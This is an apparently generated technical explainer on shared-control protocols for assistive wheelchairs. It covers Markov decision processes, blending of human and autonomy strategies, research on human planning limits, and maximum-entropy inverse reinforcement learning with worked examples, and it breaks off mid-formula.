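# Inferring a Person's Strategy from Their Commands: Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Its Limits in Human-in-the-Loop Control

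## What is shared control, and what does "the human's strategy" mean?

In shared control, a person's commands and a program's commands jointly determine what a machine does. Engineers build it into powered wheelchairs, robot arms and drones, mostly where the operator needs help but wants to stay in charge. Many papers now call it shared autonomy, which *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues, 2025) treats as the newer name for the same thing. The assisting program is called the autonomy protocol. Its designers have to write it before the user operates the machine, so any safety guarantee they make depends on a model of what the user will do.

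*Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees* (Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu, 2016) uses a small example in which a user steers a wheelchair from the lower left corner of a room to an exit at the upper right, while a robot vacuum cleaner moves around at random. The obvious route ignores the cleaner and carries a high risk of hitting it. The designers have watched the cleaner beforehand and, unlike the user, can assign probabilities to its next move. An autonomy protocol built on those probabilities may correct the user's steering, or override it in a dangerous spot.

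### The room as a Markov decision process

Jansen and colleagues divide the room into a grid and model it as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, including a starting state, and a set of actions available in each state. It also gives the probability of moving to each possible next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the machine reached that state.

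A state of the room records where the wheelchair and the cleaner are. The actions are left, right, up and down. The wheelchair doesn't always go where the command points. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which it moves as commanded with probability 0.7 and slips into each of two adjacent cells with probability 0.15. Even an eight-by-eight grid with a single cleaner has 2,304 states.

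A strategy, called a policy in machine learning, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. It is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action, and randomised otherwise. A strategy must cover all 2,304 states, including the many that a given user never visits.

Once a strategy fixes how often each action occurs, no open choices remain in the MDP, only chance. What remains is a Markov chain, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. To get the probability of moving from state s to state s′, one weights each action's transition probability by how often the strategy picks that action:

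P_σ(s, s′) = Σ_α σ(s, α) · P(s, α, s′)

Here σ is the strategy and α ranges over the actions. Suppose that in some cell "right" leads to a collision with probability 0.3 and "up" with probability 0.05. If the user commands "right" 80% of the time and "up" otherwise, the induced chain has a collision probability of 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25 for the next step. Software for checking probabilistic models routinely combines such steps to compute the probability of arriving safely from the starting corner.

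A specification is a formal requirement on that chain, which a strategy either meets or fails. Jansen and colleagues require the wheelchair to have at least a 0.7 probability of reaching the exit without a crash. A specification can also limit an expected cost, such as the average number of moves to the exit.

Unlike the specification, a reward function assigns a number to each state and action for how much an agent is taken to want it. A cost is a negative reward. Suppose each move has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −20. An agent that maximises this reward will accept an extra five percentage points of crash risk if doing so saves more than one move. Under the specification, no amount of saved time makes up for a probability below 0.7. Changing the numbers may not remove this difference, because Cubuktepe and colleagues point to a proof that rewards cannot in general express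 the requirements of temporal logic, the formal language for conditions such as "no crash until the exit".

### Commands, strategies, rewards and intents

A command is a single input at a single moment, such as "right" when the cleaner is two cells away. The strategy is the whole rule behind such inputs, and nobody observes it. Jansen and colleagues assume that a user's recorded commands are one realisation of an underlying strategy, much as a run of heads and tails is one realisation of a coin's bias. They call that strategy the human strategy, though they acknowledge that it is "not directly issued by a human". The designers use it as a stand-in for the person and infer it from the commands by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function under which the commands make sense.

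The reward function is also part of the model, so it can depend only on what the states record, which in this room is two positions. Intent is what the person is trying to bring about, and it may involve things the model leaves out.

Two users with different goals can give the same commands. For example, two users start in the same corner. One wants to leave the room, and the other wants the light switch, which is in the same grid cell as the door. Both head for that cell and swerve around the cleaner in the same places, so their recordings match command for command. They may well have the same strategy in all 2,304 states. A protocol that finishes by rolling the chair through the doorway helps the first user but takes the second away from the switch. Conversely, two people who both want to leave may steer quite differently because one is bolder about passing the cleaner.

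So the intent has to come from somewhere other than the commands. Jansen and colleagues write that they "have to assume" each command aims to satisfy the specification, which is to reach the target safely. The assumption was reasonable in their experiment because they had given their five participants exactly that goal, but nobody sets the task in a person's home.

### Why the human strategy is random

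Jansen and colleagues give three reasons why a person with a clear aim may still have a randomised strategy rather than a deterministic one. The user may be unsure what to do, particularly when the cleaner's movements make no sense to them. The user may also be tired, or the interface may misread them.

The third reason is minor with a joystick, but it can outweigh the other two with a brain-computer interface, which turns recordings of brain activity into commands. In *Context-Based Filtering for Assisted Brain-Actuated Wheelchair Driving*, Vanacker, Millán and colleagues (2007) had two able-bodied volunteers drive a simulated wheelchair using electrodes on the scalp. Twice a second, the decoder gave a probability for each of three commands, Forward, Left and Right, while the volunteers said aloud which way they meant to go. For one volunteer, the decoder's top choice matched the spoken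 direction 57% of the time on the first day and 64% on the fifth. For the other, the match rate rose from 47% on the first day to 63% on the third, then fell. Random guessing would match 33% of the time.

Training helps some people a great deal. In *Learning to control a BMI-driven wheelchair for people with severe tetraplegia*, Tonin, Perdikis and colleagues (2022) trained three tetraplegic users to operate a two-command decoder. First-session accuracy was between 43% and 55%, with timeouts counted as failures. After five months, one user reached 95%, but another never improved on his early level. The team then simulated the driving course using each user's error rate and delay. The simulated drivers reached 72.5% of the waypoints with shared control and 45.8% without it.

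Newer systems still rely on noisy signals from the user. A 2026 review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describes a robot whose users veto its movements with a brain signal that occurs when they perceive an error. The decoder recognised this signal online with 70 ± 13% accuracy. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes an AI model that helps infer what the wearer wants and then helps move a cursor or a robotic arm. The publisher's release on the same study, *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*, reports an almost fourfold gain for a paralysed participant.

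The randomness in a human strategy therefore has mixed origins, which can't be distinguished from the strategy alone. If the strategy gives "left" a probability of 0.3 in some cell, the user may want to go left three times in ten, or may always want to go right while the decoder errs three times in ten. The crash probability is the same in both cases because the wheelchair receives the same commands, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone trying to infer the user's intent.

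Fatigue fits the model less well. Jansen and colleagues consider only memoryless strategies, in which the action probabilities depend only on the current state. The model therefore represents a user who steers well for ten minutes and badly for the next ten as a mediocre driver throughout.

### Switching and blending

When a person and a program both issue commands, the designers need a rule for what the machine does if the two disagree. Switching gives one party full control at a time, while blending lets both contribute at every step. Farhadi and colleagues also mention schemes that divide the task, so that, for example, the person positions a robot hand while the program turns it and closes the grip.

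Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, argue for switching over blending. Blending needs input from the person at every step, which is exhausting over a long task, and in their view it depends heavily on guessing the person's intent correctly. In their scheme, the program runs by itself and the person may take over. An attempt to take over takes effort h and succeeds with probability p, so it is worthwhile only if p times the saving from human control exceeds h. An alert operator with p = 0.8 should try to take over once the saving exceeds 1.25h. The threshold rises to 5h for a tired operator with p = 0.2, so the program stays in control longer.

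The case for blending is largely about the person's experience. Cubuktepe and colleagues note that users usually prefer to keep as much control as possible and may be less satisfied if they lose it entirely. The complaint about intent also doesn't apply to every blending method. *SAPS* (2026) mixes a person's commands directly with the final actions of a pretrained robot model, without inferring intent.

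Two commands can't always be mixed. If the user's command is "up" and the protocol's is "right", the grid has no action halfway between them. Commands that are velocities can be averaged, but the average can be worse than either command. Averaging "up" and "down" with equal weight stops the wheelchair, and averaging a swerve to the left of an obstacle with a swerve to the right drives it straight into the obstacle.

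Probability distributions don't have this problem. Half of "up for certain" plus half of "right for certain" is a perfectly good strategy: go up with probability 0.5 and right with probability 0.5. The machine then draws one of the two and carries it out whole. (The draw has a cost of its own, since a memoryless strategy may pick "up" now and "down" a moment later.) Jansen and colleagues accordingly blend strategies. In each state s, the blended strategy gives action α the probability

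σ_blend(s, α) = b(s) · σ_human(s, α) + (1 − b(s)) · σ_autonomy(s, α)

The human weight b(s), which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the blend that comes from the person's strategy in state s. Each strategy's probabilities sum to 1, so the blend's sum to b + (1 − b) = 1. Switching is the special case in which b is always either 0 or 1. Papers differ on whether the weight is the human's share or the machine's. Farhadi and colleagues write the same formula with a coefficient α for the machine's share, so their α is 1 − b.

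Suppose the user, in a cell close to the cleaner, goes right with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1, while the autonomy strategy goes right with probability 0.2 and up with probability 0.8. Jansen and colleagues suggest giving the user's strategy a low weight, such as b = 0.1, in cells like this. The blended strategy then goes right with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27, and up with probability 0.73.

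In a weighted sum, however, neither strategy can rule out a command on its own. With b = 0.5, the user's "right" keeps a probability of at least 0.45 even if the autonomy strategy gives it zero. Vanacker and colleagues avoided averaging for this reason. They multiplied the decoder's probability for each command by a probability estimated from the surroundings and executed the command with the highest product, so a turn into a wall dropped to zero. Their filter helped when decoding was poor but sometimes reduced performance when decoding was very good.

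Designers disagree about how to set the weight. Jansen and colleagues lower b where the human strategy is likely to cause a crash. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for correcting a robot while it learns from demonstrations, gives the person more control when their command diverges from the robot's, when the robot's policy is uncertain, or when the person pushes hard on the controls. So when the person and the robot disagree, the first rule favors the robot and the second favors the person. This difference makes sense because the person in *BlenDAgger* is the teacher, while the person in the wheelchair can't predict the cleaner.

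### A five-state example

The room is too large to work through by hand, so Jansen and colleagues also give an MDP with five states, s0 to s4. The machine starts in s0, where it can take action a or action b (unrelated to the human weight). Action a leads to s1 with probability 0.6 and action b with probability 0.4; otherwise the machine moves to the harmless state s3 and stays there. In s1 it can take action c, which leads to the bad state s2 with probability 0.6, or action d, which does so with probability 0.4; otherwise it moves to the harmless state s4. Under the specification, the probability of ever reaching s2 must be at most 0.21.

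Let x be the probability that a strategy takes the riskier action a in s0, and y the probability that it takes the riskier action c in s1. The chance of getting from s0 to s1 is 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), or 0.4 + 0.2x. The second step has the same form, and the machine has to take both steps to reach s2:

Pr(reach s2) = (0.4 + 0.2x)(0.4 + 0.2y)

| Strategy | x | y | Chance of reaching s2 | Within the limit of 0.21? |
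|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest | 1 | 1 | 0.36 | No |
| Uniform | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | No |
| Safest | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | Yes |

(Cubuktepe and colleagues reprint the example with the inequality reversed, as "at least 0.21". That is a misprint, since they still count 0.16 as satisfying it.)

The limit applies to the product, so a strategy that is more cautious in one state can take more risk in the other. A strategy that always plays safe in s0 can take the riskier action in s1 up to 62.5% of the time, because 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.2 × 0.625) = 0.21. For the same reason, the risk of a blend is not generally the average of the risks of the strategies in it. An equal blend of the riskiest and safest strategies is the uniform strategy, which has a risk of 0.25, while the average of their risks, 0.36 and 0.16, is 0.26. Designers therefore have to blend the strategies first and then work out the risk from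 the resulting chain.

Jansen and colleagues use the uniform strategy as the human's strategy. This imaginary user chooses between the actions with equal probability and exceeds the limit by 0.04. The designers compute the autonomy strategy from the human one, and it has to bring the blend of the two strategies back under the limit.

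## Why can't a person simply state their strategy?

Asking a user to state their strategy directly would take many hours, even for the eight-by-eight grid with one moving obstacle. The model has 2,304 states with four actions each, and a randomised strategy assigns a probability to each action. The four probabilities in a state must sum to 1, so three of them determine the fourth, and the strategy needs 3 × 2,304 = 6,912 numbers. At one number every ten seconds, a user would need about 19 hours. Cubuktepe and colleagues also tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 40,000 states, where the strategy has 120,000 numbers and would take about two weeks to state nonstop.

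Nobody would state their strategy as a list of 6,912 unrelated numbers. People's strategies surely have more structure than that, and "Keep two cells away from the cleaner, and otherwise go up or right" covers most of the room in one sentence. That is a fair reply to the argument from size, but the sentence leaves open how often the user goes up rather than right, and what the user does when the cleaner has the chair pinned against a wall. The designers also need probabilities for states like the pinned one, where crashes happen.

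A person also can't state all of the human strategy, because it describes the commands that the machine receives, including any that the interface garbles. In the study by Vanacker and colleagues, volunteers drove using brain signals. Even if they had described every intention perfectly, they would have left out the many commands that the decoder got wrong. This problem doesn't rule out asking people for their strategy, since designers can measure a decoder's errors separately and add them in, and the problem nearly disappears with a joystick.

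### The two reasons and the source behind them

Jansen and colleagues give two reasons for not asking people to state their strategy. The main one is that a realistic model has too many states for a person to comprehend. The other is that a person may be bad at making sense of probabilities and costs. They cite no source for either claim. Cubuktepe and colleagues repeat both, and they cite Fryer and Jackson's *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making* (2008) for people's difficulty with many possibilities and with the probabilities and payoffs of paths.

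Only the first reason bears directly on stating a strategy. A user can say "I'd go right here" without any idea of how likely a crash is. Poor judgement of probabilities would instead explain why a person's strategy may be bad, and why the person can't work out a good one from the specification and state that instead. In the five-state example, the whole strategy is two numbers, x and y, which anyone could supply, and a person can see by multiplying that x = y = 0.5 breaks the limit of 0.21. In the grid, there is too much arithmetic for a person to do. The shortest trip from corner to corner takes 14 moves, and each command can turn out three ways, because the chair may slip to either side. One fixed list of 14 commands can therefore play out in 3¹⁴ ways, nearly 4.8 million, without counting the cleaner's movements.

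The cited source, by the economists Fryer and Jackson, instead presents a theoretical model of how people sort experiences into a limited number of categories. In the model, a person judges each new case by the average of the category it most resembles. Their main example is an employer who has met 45 white workers with high skills, 45 with low skills, and five black workers of each kind, but has only three categories for them. The sorting with the least total error gives each white group its own category and puts all ten black workers together. The employer then expects every black applicant to have middling skills, and discriminates without meaning to.

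The paper has no experiment of its own. The evidence it reviews concerns job applications and the recognition of faces, and Fryer and Jackson write that direct tests of the model "would be of interest". They don't discuss sequences of moves or large state spaces. At most, the model suggests an analogy in which a wheelchair user with few mental categories might treat the cleaner's rarer positions alike, though their crash risks differ. If the analogy held, more driving alone would not help, because Fryer and Jackson prove that the best categories stay the same when all of a person's experiences multiply in the same proportions. The citation is weak support for a claim about paths and their probabilities, which psychologists have tested more directly.

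### How far ahead people look

Even six states are too many for most people to search completely. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) gave 46 volunteers six boxes on a screen and two buttons. From any given box, each button always led to the same next box and brought the same gain or loss. The volunteers had to earn as much as they could in a set number of moves, between two and eight. Eight moves allow 2⁸ = 256 sequences.

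Huys and colleagues then compared models of how the volunteers chose. A model in which people evaluate every sequence of moves to its end matched 77% of the choices. The best model matched 91%. In it, people often stop looking ahead partway, especially just after a large loss, and feel some pull towards boxes that have brought good rewards in the past. That pull alone could lose them points. When volunteers had one move left in a certain box, they chose a loss of 20 points over a gain of 20 about 40% of the time, apparently because the losing move usually led towards a big reward, even though they now had no moves left to reach it.

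Stopping at losses wasn't a sensible way to save effort either. The large loss was 140 points for one group, 100 for another and 70 for the third, while the largest gain was always 140. In the first group, some equally good route always avoided the large loss, so volunteers could ignore whatever lay behind it without giving up any points. In the third group, ignoring it meant giving up many points, yet the volunteers cut their search short about as readily in all three groups. Simple dislike of losses doesn't explain this, because the evidence for stopping remained after the team allowed for the volunteers weighing losses about 1.4 times as heavily as equal gains.

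An interview may miss how a person's strategy changes on longer problems. In the experiment, volunteers in the 70-point group accepted the large loss when it came first in a three-move problem and led to a bigger reward. When the same three moves ended a five-move problem, they tended to avoid the loss and miss the reward, even though they were in the same box with the same number of moves left. A designer who asked about each state separately would record the first choice, but the user might make the second on a longer trip.

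An interview also gives people more time than driving does. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, had 30 people play a three-stage game about 400 times. Each first-stage choice led to one of two second-stage states with probability 0.7 and to the other with probability 0.3. Second-stage choices led in the same way to four end states, one of which held a point. The point stayed in place for about five rounds on average before moving. Half the players had two seconds to respond at each stage, and the other half had 0.7 seconds.

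A player's choice after a win shows how far ahead they plan. Someone who plans through both stages aims for the end state that just held the point. Someone who plans through one stage aims for the second-stage state they passed through on the way, and someone who doesn't plan repeats whatever they did. If the first transition was likely and the second unlikely, the two-stage planner should switch to the other first choice, while the one-stage planner should stay. If both transitions were unlikely, the one-stage planner should switch instead.

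Both groups turned out to mix two-stage and one-stage planning, and the hurried group leaned more on the one-stage kind. Where planning stopped, learned values filled in the rest. For a player who looks k steps ahead, Keramati and colleagues write the value of an action as

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏ · Q_habit

Here the r terms are the rewards the player foresees, γ is a discount between 0 and 1 for each step of delay, and Q_habit is a value remembered from earlier rounds for the choice that comes next. When k = 0, the player relies on habit alone. If a wheelchair user behaves like these players, they will plan further ahead when dictating a strategy at a desk than when they later have to dodge the cleaner. This extrapolates from an abstract game, but the direction of the effect seems clear enough.

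Habits vary in strength. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, participants had 600 milliseconds to respond. The influence of a practised sequence of actions varied with how often they had repeated it. For at least half of the participants, its influence also depended on whether the habit served the current goal.

In the same experiments, Keramati and colleagues' players correctly treated likely and unlikely transitions differently, even with 0.7 seconds to respond. They had only two probabilities to deal with, had hundreds of rounds of practice, and didn't have to state the probabilities as numbers. Still, people who couldn't handle probabilities at all would have chosen differently. So the laboratory evidence supports the first reason, that people don't survey all the possibilities, rather better than the second.

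Foresight also seems to vary between situations in more realistic tasks. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite a 2025 finding by Eluchans and colleagues that people adjust their planning depth to the demands of the task. Kim and colleagues analysed the behaviour of 52 people who crossed a simulated road on foot, and of 47 people who overtook cars on a simulated highway in a 2024 study by Lee and colleagues. They predicted the pedestrians' next action correctly 64.7% of the time when they allowed for limited foresight, compared with 54.9% when they assumed unlimited foresight.

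Designers also couldn't write one strategy for everybody instead of asking each person, because strategies differ between people. Even among the healthy volunteers in the experiment by Huys and colleagues, those who reported more symptoms of low mood were more likely to stop their search at a large loss.

### Planning on a simplified version of the problem

So far, the user has the same room in mind as the designers and merely fails to search it thoroughly. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, argue that people also leave out parts of the problem before they start to plan. They treat this as a trade-off. Let c be the set of obstacles that a person bothers to consider, and π_c the best plan for a maze that has only those obstacles. The worth of the simplification is then

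VOR(c) = U(π_c) − |c|

where U(π_c) measures how well that plan works in the real maze, and |c| is the number of obstacles in the set. Leaving out a wall on the far side of the maze saves effort and costs nothing. Leaving out one that blocks the planned route saves the same effort and spoils the plan.

In their first experiment, 161 people steered a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each, so each maze had 2⁷ = 128 possible simplified versions. After each maze, participants rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They gave higher ratings to obstacles that were more worth keeping according to the formula. This held when the obstacles vanished as soon as the participant began to move, which forced people to plan the route in advance. Because such ratings rely on introspection, Ho and colleagues also tested memory by showing participants two obstacles and asking which one had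 been in the maze. The formula predicted both how often people answered correctly and how confident they were.

These mazes did not change and were fully visible, so the wheelchair room is a harder case. Suppose a user's simplified room leaves out the cleaner, as the obvious route in Jansen and colleagues' example does. The 2,304 states then shrink to at most 64, one for each position of the chair. If asked which way they would go from a given cell, the user would name the same direction wherever the cleaner was. Then they would set off, notice the cleaner two cells away, and swerve. Their answer would have been sincere but wrong in exactly the states that the safety calculation depends on.

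### What practice changes

Short laboratory games may understate what practised people can do. Keramati and colleagues' game, for example, has no third step, so nobody can plan that far ahead in it. Chess is so complex that researchers struggle to measure how far ahead a player is looking. Van Opheusden, Galbiati and colleagues (2021) therefore chose a game of intermediate complexity, a relative of tic-tac-toe played on a four-by-nine board, in which the first player to get four in a row wins. They checked their model of the players against moves, response times and eye movements.

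*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023), the published version of the study, reports that players searched deeper as they got better. A commentary, *Searching for answers* (2023), places the result in an old dispute over whether expertise is mostly recognising patterns or looking ahead. Medical Xpress (2023) quotes Wei Ji Ma, one of the researchers, as saying that even "a relatively modest amount of practice" can deepen planning. Ma also said that researchers still have to connect planning in the laboratory with planning in real life.

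This is evidence against the view that people are hopelessly short-sighted, and someone who drives a wheelchair every day has had far more practice than any volunteer in these studies. But practice doesn't necessarily make a strategy easier to state, and in theory it could make it harder. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* presents a mathematical model of an agent that plans only as long as planning is worth the effort. As the agent gains experience, its remembered values become accurate, further planning adds little, and the agent searches less deeply. On this account, an experienced driver steers well while hardly planning at all.

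The two results don't have to conflict. In a board game, new positions keep coming up, so searching longer helps, whereas a familiar room mostly presents the same few situations. The wheelchair falls somewhere between the two because the cleaner changes even though the room stays the same.

### Asking for a requirement or a reward instead

If stating a strategy is too demanding, the user might instead state what they want, as a specification or a reward function, and leave the rest to the machine. Both are much shorter than a strategy.

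The wheelchair's specification is one line long: with probability at least 0.7, no crash until the exit. In the formal language, "until" requires the chair to reach the exit eventually. "Never crash" would not require this, so a chair could satisfy it by dodging the cleaner forever. The formula also doesn't cover crashes after the exit. Even specialists make mistakes when writing specifications. Cubuktepe and colleagues' five-state example contains a misprinted inequality that, taken literally, accepts the riskiest strategy and rejects the safest.

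Checking a formula someone else wrote is hard too. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann asked 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, whether given formulas would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a grid-based game of capture the flag. On average, they were right 45% of the time. They tended to approve formulas, good or bad, and those with training tended to be overconfident. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman et al., 2022) found recurring misreadings among both students and researchers who worked with a related language, such as assuming that a condition applies at all times when the formula imposes it only at the start. A language model can now translate plain English into a formula, but someone still has to check that the formula means what the user wanted, and Siu and colleagues' participants did badly at that step.

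Rewards look easier to state. In principle, a reward function needs a number for every state and action, or 9,216 numbers in the small grid. Kim and colleagues cite the difficulty of defining a reward for every state as a reason to infer it from behaviour. In practice, designers build the function from a few features, such as the distances to the obstacle and the goal that Cubuktepe and colleagues use. Designers could ask a user for a weight on each feature.

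People have trouble predicting what behaviour a set of weights will produce. A user might call a crash 20 times as bad as an extra move and think that cautious, without seeing how much safety an assistant with those weights will give up for a slightly shorter route. Experts make a similar mistake. Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), watched practitioners design rewards for a learning program. Many judged how good each action was on its own, although the program maximises the total reward over time, so they ended up rewarding behaviour they didn't want.

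### Acting without being able to say

Driving is much easier than describing how one drives. On a 14-move trip, the user gives 14 commands, each for the situation they are in at that moment. To describe their strategy, they would have to say in advance what they would do in all 2,304 situations, most of which they will never encounter.

Habit makes a strategy even harder to state. Keramati and colleagues describe the habitual part of the mind as a store of past returns with no model of the surroundings. If that is right, a user can have a well-founded sense that "left" is good here but be unable to explain why. They may also be unable to say what they would do if the cleaner were one cell closer, even though they may well do the right thing when that happens.

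None of the planning experiments compared people's written statements of their rule with what they did, so they don't measure this gap directly. Ho and colleagues came closest, but they asked about obstacles, not actions. The experiments do show that researchers can recover a good deal from choices alone. Huys and colleagues used only button presses to detect a habit of giving up at large losses, which was costing some volunteers money. Few of those volunteers would probably have listed this habit if asked.

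Cubuktepe and colleagues used this approach. They built a simulation of the room and had people drive in it, one command at a time. The recordings provide some evidence about the states the drivers passed through but no direct evidence about the others, so the designers have to fill in the rest using an assumption about why the drivers chose as they did.

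## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn commands into a strategy?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), designers assume that a user chooses commands to earn reward, as defined by some reward function. They find a reward function that makes the recorded commands likely, then calculate how someone with that function would steer in every state, including those that nobody visited. Jansen and colleagues used this method to fit a separate strategy to each of five wheelchair drivers. Cubuktepe and colleagues applied it to three people who directed a simulated drone to patrol certain regions and avoid enemy aircraft.

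### Origins

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward and searches for a strategy that collects as much of it as possible. IRL starts from behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Control theorists have worked on a version of this problem since 1964, when Rudolf Kalman studied which costs would make a given controller optimal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem for learning agents in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in 2000. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write that this work was meant to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward from which they could learn to behave well. Ng and Russell also expected a reward to be a much shorter description of behaviour than a strategy. In the wheelchair room, a strategy has 6,912 independent numbers, while a reward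 may need only two.

The main difficulty, clear from the start, was that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because every strategy earns the same total. Ng and Russell therefore chose a reward under which the demonstrated strategy beats every alternative by some margin. Brian Ziebart and colleagues objected in 2010 that this assumes the demonstrated strategy is clearly the best. Real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes poor, and people care about things that the designers leave out.

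A user might choose a shortcut on seven trips out of ten and a detour on the other three. Someone who always maximises reward would use both routes only if they were worth exactly the same. But then a 50–50 or 99–1 split would fit just as well, so the designers would learn nothing from this user choosing the shortcut more often.

### Features and feature counts

Most early IRL methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features, which are numbers that designers calculate from a state and an action, such as the distance to the cleaner:

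r(s, a) = θ₁ · f₁(s, a) + θ₂ · f₂(s, a) + …

Here the f terms are the features and the θ terms are the unknown weights. The expected reward of a whole trip is then the same weighted sum, with each feature replaced by its expected total over the trip. These expected totals are called feature counts.

Pieter Abbeel and Ng built on this in 2004. If a person's reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, any strategy with the same feature counts as the person's earns the same reward, whatever the weights are. A machine can therefore do as well as the person without learning the weights.

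Many strategies can match the same counts. Suppose a user's average distance from the cleaner is two cells. One matching strategy always keeps the chair exactly two cells away. Another spends half the time one cell away, right next to the cleaner, and the other half three cells away. A safety calculation would give very different results for these two drivers, so designers need a rule for choosing between the strategies.

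### Maximum entropy and Boltzmann-rational choice

Ziebart's rule is to choose the most random strategy that matches the counts, to avoid adding any pattern that the data don't require. Randomness is measured by entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the probabilities of the actions. Entropy is 0 for a certain choice, 0.61 for a 70–30 choice between two actions and ln 2 = 0.69 for an even one. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention a further argument from game theory. Suppose an adversary may pick the truth from everything that fits the data, and a forecaster is penalized for giving a low probability to what happens. The maximum-entropy forecast minimizes the worst expected penalty.

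Under this rule, the probability of an action is proportional to exp Q, where Q is the value of taking the action and then carrying on in the same manner. Researchers call a person who chooses like this Boltzmann-rational. For any two actions a and a′ in the same state,

ln(σ(s, a) / σ(s, a′)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)

A difference of 0 gives an even choice, a difference of 0.85 gives 70–30 and a difference of 3 gives about 95–5. A Boltzmann-rational user therefore makes mistakes, but makes serious ones less often. The formula also fixes the scale of the weights, since they measure how much the user wants something relative to how erratically the user chooses. If designers double every weight, the 70–30 choice becomes 84–16.

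*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that two models of choice lead to the same formula. In the economists' model, people always pick the best option, but they have passing preferences that an observer can't see. If those preferences follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choices look Boltzmann-rational to the observer. In the machine-learning model, people earn a bonus for acting randomly. Both models give exactly the same probabilities, so an observer couldn't tell them apart from any number of recorded commands.

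Rawat and Rust doubt that anyone cares about entropy for its own sake, and the first version seems more psychologically plausible. Gleave and Toyer suggest that the randomness could instead represent mistakes. As with decoder errors, the crash probability is the same under either interpretation, but overriding a command helps the user only if the command was a mistake rather than a passing preference.

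### The algorithm

Gleave and Toyer set out the 2010 version of Ziebart's method, maximum causal entropy IRL. Designers begin with a guess at the weights, which gives them a reward r. They then work backwards from the end of the trip with three formulas:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

σ(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

V(s) is the value of being in state s, and γ is the discount for each step of delay. The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a softened maximum of the Q values. It exceeds the largest Q, which ordinary planning would use as V(s), by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. The third formula turns the values into a strategy.

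Next, the designers work forwards. The strategy and the transition probabilities together give a Markov chain, and from the chain they calculate the feature counts that this strategy would produce. They compare these with the counts in the recordings and adjust each weight:

θ ← θ + α · (observed count − expected count)

The number α is a small step size. If the user passed the cleaner more often than the strategy predicts, the weight on passing goes up. The designers repeat both passes until the predicted counts match the user's.

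Gleave and Toyer show that, with enough data, these adjustments also move the weights towards those that make the recorded commands most probable. So a designer who finds the entropy principle unconvincing can derive the same algorithm from maximum likelihood, as long as they accept that people are Boltzmann-rational.

The formula for Q uses the designers' transition probabilities, so it assumes that the user knows how the cleaner tends to move. But in Jansen and colleagues' example, the real user doesn't know this.

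The five-state example is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the recorded user picks the two actions equally often in s0 and in s1, and so reaches the bad state s2 on 25% of runs. A run ends at s2, s3 or s4, and there is no discount. The only feature is whether the run reaches s2, and the designers start by giving it a weight of −1.

In s1, action c leads to s2 with probability 0.6, so its Q is −0.6. Action d has a Q of −0.4. Therefore V(s1) = ln(e^(−0.6) + e^(−0.4)) = 0.198, and the fitted user picks c with probability 0.45. One step earlier, action a has a Q of 0.6 × 0.198 = 0.119 and action b has a Q of 0.4 × 0.198 = 0.079, so the fitted user picks a with probability 0.51. Together, these probabilities give a 24.6% chance of reaching s2. The observed 25% is slightly higher, so the designers make the weight a little less negative and repeat the calculation until the counts match,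 at a weight of about −0.46.

At that point the fitted user picks a 52% of the time and c 48% of the time, while the real user picked each half the time. One weight can't fit both probabilities, and the method matches feature counts, not individual commands. V(s1) is positive even though no reward in the example is, because s1 offers a choice and the method counts randomness as a benefit. The fitted user leans towards a, the riskier action, partly because it more often leads to a state with a choice.

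Adding a second feature that counts visits to s1 would make the fit exact. The weight on s2 would then be 0, and the weight on s1 would be −0.69, which cancels the value of the choice. But this user chose by flipping a coin, so neither set of weights describes anything the user wanted.

In the wheelchair grid, the entropy of a choice among four directions can add as much as ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to the total reward per move. If the penalty for a step is well below that, the fitted user can gain by taking extra steps. Designers keep the totals finite by discounting future rewards or limiting the length of a trip.

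### The shortcut example

Suppose a user has two routes to the exit. The shortcut takes 4 steps and passes the cleaner once, while the detour takes 8 steps and avoids it. The user takes the shortcut on 70% of trips. Let c be the penalty for each step and p the penalty for passing the cleaner.

After choosing a route, the user has only one action available at each step. The softened maximum over a single action is just its Q, so the costs simply add up:

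Q(shortcut) = −4c − p

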